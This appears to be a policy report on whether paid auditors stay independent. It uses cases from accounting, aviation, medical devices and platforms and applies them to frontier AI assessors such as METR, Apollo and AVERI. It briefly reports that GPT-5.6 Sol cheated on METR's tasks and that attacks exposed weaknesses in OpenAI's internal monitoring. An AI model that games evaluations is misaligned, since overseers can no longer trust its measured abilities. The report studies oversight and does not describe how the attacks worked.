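Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen therefore risked losing both the audit and the other work if it challenged Enron's accounts.

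Having many clients doesn't protect an auditor's judgement if the people making the judgement depend on one of them. Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose it, but the partners who ran the account in Houston depended on it far more. When an accounting specialist at Andersen objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from the account.

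Andersen's staff also destroyed Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Public companies still pay their auditors, but the Act changed the relationship in several ways:

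- A committee of independent directors, and not the managers, hires the auditor and sets its fee.
- The auditor may not sell the client most kinds of consulting.
- The partner in charge of the audit must change every five years.
- A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year.
- A non-profit board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them.

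Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but the Act that Congress passed requires only a change of audit partner. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

The oversight board's inspections check auditors' work, as repeat readings did in Gujarat. In 2023, inspectors still found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed. That does not mean the accounts were wrong, and inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits. Firms can also cheat on the inspections. KPMG, another large accounting firm, hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. The SEC fined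 the firm $50 million in 2019.

Credit ratings provide further evidence that the source of an assessor's income matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared the ratings two agencies gave the same companies, where one agency was paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

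### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but it lets Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees have official authority, but Boeing pays their salaries and manages their careers. This gives them excellent access and technical knowledge but very little independence.

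Its weakness became clear with the 737 MAX, whose new software could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and some FAA engineers responsible for the certification did not know how much it had changed. A single faulty sensor could activate it. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

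The mistake was similar to Larkfield's, because officials were relying on an assessment of an earlier version. A separate auditor with full access to Boeing's records might have noticed the mismatch. A Boeing employee might have noticed it too, but would then have had to tell a manager that a late change could delay the aircraft. In a 2016 Boeing survey, about 40% of the employees who did this work and answered the question reported undue pressure.

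Congress changed the delegation system in 2020 but did not abolish it. The FAA's acting head had told Congress in 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA must now approve the individuals whom a manufacturer selects, give them advisers from its own staff, and penalise managers who interfere with their work. Manufacturers must tell the agency about software that can act on the controls without a pilot's command.

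Boeing's arrangement is closer to government-backed self-certification than to an outside audit, so it does not show that hired auditors would have failed in the same way. The FAA also had the power to ground the aircraft, which a hired auditor would not have, and it used that power after the second crash.

### Breast implants and the announced visit

In Europe, private companies called notified bodies certify many medical devices before sale. National authorities approve the notified bodies, but manufacturers choose and pay them. A manufacturer can therefore look for a cheaper or less demanding one.

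The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under this system. To save money, it filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland of Germany, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 but never examined its business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French officials found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

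PIP deceived TÜV, so TÜV could have failed even if it had no desire to please its client. The required checks were also too narrow. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. An inspector could therefore do everything the rules clearly required without discovering what was in the implants.

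EU legislators rewrote the rules in 2017. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. Teams of national and European experts examine the notified bodies before they are approved. The stricter rules created a shortage of notified bodies, because fewer organisations qualified while manufacturers needed new certificates. In 2023, the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain the new certificates.

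An AI auditor who reads only the documents a developer provides is in TÜV's position. Larkfield could show the auditor excellent records for one version of its model and sell another, by mistake or on purpose. Even an assessor who tests the right model may fail to find the input that makes it dangerous, whereas a laboratory can identify industrial silicone in a sample with confidence.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

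The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes these as audits of compliance with the Act. The Act requires these companies to assess and reduce risks to society, so an auditor must sometimes judge whether a company has done enough.

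Legislators included several protections that other industries had adopted after failures. An audit firm must not have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain what it will do instead.

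The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential passages from the public copy. The European Commission receives the whole report, whereas Illinois officials will have to work from a redacted copy.

Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and the largest accounting firms wrote most of them. Some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This was cautious, but it left readers without an independent judgement on some of the most disputed questions.

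The scheme is too new to show whether these protections keep auditors honest. The Commission's power to investigate and fine the platforms itself is the scheme's most useful feature for finding out. If officials find a serious violation where an auditor gave a positive opinion, outsiders can ask why the auditor missed it. A similar comparison would be difficult in Illinois, where no agency has the job of repeating an auditor's work.

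### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is an example of an audit requirement that is easy to avoid. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tools for race and sex bias. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tools.

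The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though doing so might break others.

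Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. A company can avoid the audit by concluding that its recruiters rely on the software less than this.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders cannot tell which employers the law covers, so the missing reports do not prove that anyone broke it.

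A later search found more audits, but they were still rare. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, according to an industry report, and such software often includes automated screening. The city has no central collection of audits, and some employers or auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

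The published results are also hard to interpret. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the impact ratios in an earlier set of 13 reports were above 0.8. But many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the missing information can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. It also selects 10 of 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be about 0.73.

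The law leaves much of the method to auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules do not settle how auditors get access to a tool, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. The rules also do not make clear whether the audit should cover only the software or the whole hiring decision. Gerchick and colleagues cite the danger of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that gives the best-looking numbers.

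New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). All 32 companies had published audits, so the department's review could not catch employers that had ignored the law entirely.

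The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. The city cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that advises employers on such audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

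The city may enforce the law more actively in future. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. Employers can face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

The Illinois law avoids two of New York's problems. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue leave a developer less room to decide that it isn't covered, and it applies to so few companies that the attorney general could easily notice a missing report. But like New York's law, it sets no pass mark, and Illinois officials will also need the expertise to recognise a poor audit.

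### When can company-paid audits work?

None of these cases shows that auditors paid by their clients must be dishonest. Even under Gujarat's usual system, a related study by Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Such a reputation is more useful to a client that needs to convince others, such as a bank or a regulator, than to one that only needs a signature.

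Reputation might matter more in AI, where a few well-known assessors would share the work and a public failure could ruin one of them. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets can give auditors better incentives, but say recent American history suggests this is not enough without regulatory oversight. Andersen was one of the best-known accounting firms, and its concern for its reputation did not prevent its audit failures at Enron.

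The comparisons with AI break down in different places.

| Industry | Is there a settled standard? | How can a wrong verdict come to light? | How many clients can an auditor have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories in Gujarat | Yes, a legal limit for each pollutant | A second reading days later | Up to 15 a year for each team |
| Company accounts | Yes, detailed accounting rules that still require judgement | Inspections, corrected accounts or bankruptcy | Hundreds or thousands for the largest firms |
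| Boeing aircraft | Yes, detailed safety rules, though less settled for new software | Test flights, incidents and crashes | One, which is also the employer |
| Breast implants | Yes, an approved design and materials | Laboratory tests and reports of ruptures | Many manufacturers |
| Large platforms | Partly; some duties are specific, others broad | Commission investigations and outside research | A few of about two dozen platforms |
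| Hiring software | A formula, but no pass mark | Recalculation, if the data are available | Many employers |
| Frontier AI | Mostly the developer's own framework | Repeat tests for some claims, perhaps only a catastrophe for others | Very few |

Gujarat's repeat readings worked because an engineer could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet about ten days later and compare the two numbers. A second auditor could recheck parts of an AI audit in much the same way, and would find the same version number in Larkfield's test log as the first auditor did. But repeating a measurement could not settle whether stopping 95% of dangerous requests was enough.

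Random assignment is also harder when there are few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and most factories were in the textile industry, so one competent firm could replace another. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model, and each needs time to learn how a particular developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. A longer assignment would help an assessor get to know Larkfield, but would also give the assessor more time to become attached to it.

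## How independent are today's AI assessors, and what would keep them so?

The few organisations that can assess a frontier model depend on developers for access, and many of their staff and donors know one another. They differ most on whether to accept payment from developers. METR refuses it, while Apollo Research asks for the market rate.

### METR takes no fees but signs confidentiality agreements

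METR has never accepted funding from an AI company, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Most of its income comes from foundations and wealthy individuals. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in commitments over six months, announced in August 2026. METR does accept free use of models from developers, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the suppliers.

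METR gets some of its money from governments. The European AI Office pays it for technical advice, and AISI is one of its donors. AISI has also asked METR to review the July 2026 test in which models attacked real targets. METR is financially independent of the companies whose models misbehaved, but not of AISI, which ran the test.

METR's confidentiality terms have improved since its first tests, of GPT-4 and Claude. It had no right to share the results of those tests outside the companies, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* states that they were not audits. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary. The two sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, but OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk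 that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to OpenAI's review. The published text supports this, because it includes a finding that is embarrassing for OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up, so often that METR could not measure its ability reliably. The estimate was about 11 hours of skilled human work if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success.

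Sato, who works at METR, also lists what the developer's review removed from a report on an earlier OpenAI model, including details of a checklist and longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato says none of the cuts affected the conclusions. Such a list helps readers, but they still have to trust METR about what the missing passages contained.

METR also restricts what its own staff say about developers. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells them not to comment on a developer based on non-public information, and to avoid sweeping statements about what a company can do outside official communications. Staff should not even confirm that METR lacks access to something, because that also reveals information. These rules make developers more willing to share secrets. But if Larkfield, the invented developer with the outdated filter test, refused to let METR see its new model,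 the public might never find out.

### Other assessors charge developers

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in older industries. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps staff off evaluations of any developer in which they have a financial interest. The norms require accurate reporting but do not address whether clients may review a text before publication.

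Apollo used to rely more on philanthropy, including a $2,178,700 grant from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research general support*). In January 2026, it became a public benefit corporation, a company that may make profits but has a stated social purpose. It also announced money from investors and a separate team to sell tools that monitor AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). To protect its purpose, it reserved one of its three board seats for an independent "mission director", who is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations.

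FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research and consulting, charges for-profit developers market rates where practical so that donors do not subsidise them. It caps income from these developers at 10% of total revenue, according to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*. FAR.AI signs non-disclosure agreements and often cannot discuss its tests of unreleased models. But it will not give up its freedom to comment on public models, and it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. It may delay publication until a developer fixes a dangerous flaw, but not to protect a company from competitive harm.

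Irregular, a security firm formerly called Pattern Labs, tests models' hacking abilities for developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025, it announced that it had raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI. The Illinois ban on financial interests between auditor and developer does not clearly cover an investor with shares in both.

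Accounting and security firms depend on client fees and already work for AI companies. Schellman, whose chief executive criticised the White House accord, certified Anthropic's AI management system in 2025. PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, became OpenAI's biggest business customer and first reseller in 2024. An auditor that resells a developer's product would lose sales if its audit report put customers off.

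### AVERI wants to set standards

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes outside audits and works on standards for them. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years, co-founded it. He said AVERI is a think tank and does not want to become an auditor, although it plans some pilot audits with companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

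AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, towards a goal of $13 million to fund 14 staff for two years. Unlike METR, it accepts donations from current employees of frontier developers, except executives. Brundage reports in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding and that five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have offered it free use of their models.

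Two of AVERI's other funders have an interest in the rules it helps to write. Fathom promotes IVOs, and the AI Underwriting Company works on insurance for AI. People from both also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper by Brundage and colleagues. An insurer has good reason to want accurate audits, because it pays when an auditor misses something. But it may care less about harms its policies exclude, such as a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover.

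### Fees and free computing

The simplest way for an assessor to lose its independence is to depend financially on the companies it evaluates. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough for this to happen. An auditor with 50 clients that pay the same amount loses 2% of its income if an unhappy one leaves, while a specialist in frontier models with five such clients loses 20%.

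A contract can also prevent an assessor from disclosing who paid for its work. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. The contract kept Epoch from disclosing this until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had scored well on the test. Readers could not take the payment into account, though it does not show that the score was wrong. Epoch now relies mainly on donations, and its *Our funding* page lists its larger donors, including one that gave $22.7 million in October 2026.

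METR's refusal of fees is the strongest answer to concerns about financial influence, but it has drawbacks. Donors pay for work that benefits some of the world's richest companies. They might also stop giving, and those who give because they fear a catastrophe may prefer alarming results. Free computing is a smaller concern while METR has tens of millions of dollars of its own, but a poorer assessor might struggle to replace it.

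FAR.AI's cap is a compromise that limits how much work the organisation can do. Under the cap, a group with $10 million in revenue could take $1 million a year from all for-profit developers combined. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so $1 million would pay for one to three audits a year.

Apollo replies that paid assessors can follow strict rules, and its conduct offers some support. It gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, whereas a firm that cared only about pleasing its client would have written something reassuring. One reason was that the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop, according to the system card quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

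### Dependence on access

An assessor that refuses payment from AI developers still needs them to provide access. METR lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR could test an American company's public model through an ordinary account, but it would not get the model's hidden reasoning, the version without safeguards or the company's answers to its questions.

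A developer can therefore punish a critic by not inviting it back, but METR has criticized developers anyway. In October 2026, it published vulnerabilities that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found during three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring. Anthropic has also continued to work with METR despite its critical reviews of the company's risk reports. However, both companies chose to invite criticism, and a less tolerant developer might never give METR access.

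Redwood says it can risk offending developers. Buck writes that losing official relationships with them would be "a bummer" but would not threaten Redwood's survival, because most of its work does not depend on those relationships. An organisation that only assesses frontier models is not free to offend developers in the same way.

### Shared staff and outlook

Assessors recruit from developers because few other people know how companies train frontier models. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and, when she left, signed an agreement not to disparage the company. She later received legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable, and sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any conflict with METR's work. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano. He had also worked at OpenAI, and later led safety work at the US government's testing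 institute. Apollo's first mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, also used to work at OpenAI.

Kahn reports that developers also often lure qualified people away from assessors with lucrative offers. An assessor who hopes for such an offer might hesitate to embarrass a potential employer.

Former employees may judge a developer more harshly than people who never worked there. Brundage, Barnes and Kokotajlo all left OpenAI and have pressed for more outside scrutiny. A subtler danger is that assessors and developers share assumptions. Many people at METR, Apollo and the developers worry most about loss of control, so all of them could overlook a different kind of harm. Selling shares and recusing staff cannot correct that, but adding people from other fields to the assessment team might help.

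### Selling other services

An assessor that sells a developer anything besides assessments has a second source of income to protect. Among the specialists, the clearest example is Apollo, which sells monitoring tools. If Larkfield bought one to watch its agents, Apollo could not neutrally judge whether Larkfield's monitoring worked. Apollo has put its product team in a separate arm, which helps, but the same shareholders own both arms. Apollo's published norms restrict grants and investments from the organisations it evaluates but do not mention selling products to them.

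Ordinary testing can create the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum describes some outside assessors as extra capacity for developers that need more staff or expertise. This work is legitimate, but an assessor that does it for a developer should not later audit that developer.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

A public body could assign auditors, so that developers could not shop for a lenient one. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, already allows a regulator to commission an assessment. In the Gujarat experiment, random assignment of auditors was part of a package that sharply cut false reports. But the public body would need to know which auditors were competent, and politicians could use assignments to reward or punish a company, much as they can pressure government testers.

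Under a pooled-fee system, developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would hire the assessors, so an assessor's income would not depend on satisfying one client. Cost should not be a serious obstacle, since a moderate audit at $1 million would cost Larkfield 0.05% of its annual revenue. The difficulty is who controls the fund. If developers ran it, they could cut off a strict assessor's income just as a single client could.

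Rotating auditors limits how long each one has to grow attached to a client, but it also loses knowledge of the client. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and a new auditor each year would spend much of its time learning how the company works. Replacing only the person who leads the audit every few years, as US accounting rules require, would lose less. Rotation works best if the next auditor can read the previous one's notes, which Illinois allows a developer to keep on its own premises.

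A ban on selling other services would remove the second income. But some specialists would have to choose between audits and the rest of their business, and several might give up audits. A narrower ban, covering only services provided in the previous year or two and related to the subject of the audit, would keep more of them in the market.

### Checking auditors and holding them responsible

In a repeat check, a second team redoes part of an audit without warning. This requires more money and a second round of access. Documents are simpler to recheck than AI models, which also require care with statistics. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs, so one test is weak evidence. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, an auditor who runs a test 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of seeing no misbehaviour. Two honest auditors could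 easily disagree, so a regulator should not punish one of them on the basis of a single repeat.

Registering auditors lets the public see who is auditing and lets the state revoke an auditor's registration. But it does little for the quality of audits unless someone also sets a minimum standard. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines the case for making it a profession.

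Brundage proposes a stronger institution, modelled on the board that oversees financial auditors in the United States. It would pay its staff more than government salaries, and could impose fines and withdraw accreditation. Creating it would require legislation and funding, and it would compete with auditors for the same experts.

If auditors were liable for false reports, they would have more to lose than a client. SB 1047's maximum penalty of $10 million was more than AVERI had raised when it launched, so a similar fine could destroy a small assessor. Auditors would need insurance and might fill their reports with caveats. Limiting liability to knowing or reckless falsehoods would reduce both effects, but would leave carelessness to professional discipline.

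Auditors also need protection if they take serious findings to the government. FAR.AI says it may involve oversight bodies when warranted, but that non-disclosure agreements can limit what it reports publicly. A law could void contract terms that prevent an auditor from giving officials evidence of a grave danger. Developers might then share less with auditors, and officials would have to keep the secrets they received. These drawbacks are small compared with those of the other remedies, and the law would matter most when an auditor's client had ignored a warning.

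### The remedies in five schemes

The table compares how far five schemes use these remedies. AB 1405 governs auditors but does not require any developer to hire one.

| Remedy | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | EU Code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body assigns the auditor | No | No | No | No | No |
| Pooled fees | No | No | No | No | No |
| Rotation | Left to agency rules | No | No | No | No |
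| Limits on other services | Left to agency rules | Disclosure of conflicts | Auditors may not evaluate their own work | No financial dependence on the developer | None |
| Repeat checks | None, but test records had to allow them | None | None, but auditors keep records for ten years | The Commission can run its own tests under the AI Act | None |
| Registration | No, but the agency would set requirements | No | Yes, from 2029 | No | No |
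| Liability for false reports | Up to $10 million for related violations | None in the Act | Possible removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | None in the Code | None |
| Route from auditor to government | Whistleblower rules covered contractors who assessed risk | The developer sends a redacted report | The report goes only to the client | The developer sends available reports; evaluators may describe their access directly | None |

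All five let the company choose and pay its auditor, so they rely on other protections against the resulting pressure. SB 1047 had the firmest penalties for auditors, and AB 1405 has the clearest rules on conflicts of interest. Only the EU's system lets officials readily repeat the work, and that power comes from the AI Act, not the Code. The accord has none of the eight remedies.

Independence is only part of what makes an assessment system useful. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Even a fully independent auditor could do all three if its instructions were poor. The Illinois audit, for example, focuses on catastrophes, so it doesn't help someone who loses a job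 because of a biased model.

### Are there enough auditors for 2028?

Compliance audits alone should not need many people. Suppose ten developers in Illinois must be audited every year, and each audit takes five people four months. That is 200 person-months of work, or about 17 full-time auditors. The large accounting firms could easily supply that many, and EY's *AI assessments* presents accountants as "already equipped" for the task. That is true for the parts that involve checking records, signatures and internal controls.

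Too few people can tell whether a test of a frontier model was any good. METR, one of the best-funded specialists, lists two evaluations of new models for 2026, alongside its reviews and investigations. Neither METR nor AVERI aims to become an auditor. The specialists that do sell their services often sell other things, so strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool further. The same people are also needed for the tests in the EU Code and at government institutes.

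Pay makes this harder to fix. Barnes explains that METR has to compete with frontier developers for staff. A yearly compliance audit with a modest fee will not attract many people who could work at those developers. Brundage suggests mixed teams, with staff from an accounting firm, a cybersecurity firm and a safety non-profit, and perhaps an academic. Ten teams would then need only ten or twenty specialists in frontier models in total. That is achievable by 2028, provided those specialists are free to work on audits and do not have disqualifying ties to the developer.

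Brundage also worries that auditors will produce many poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines. The accord's December deadline is the first to create that risk. Illinois has allowed more time, but its law does not pay for training. interface wants European governments to support new assessors with grants and competitions, and to expand their own testing institutes. Grants could help small groups enter the market without depending on a developer for their first contract, though training experienced assessors takes longer than approving the funding.
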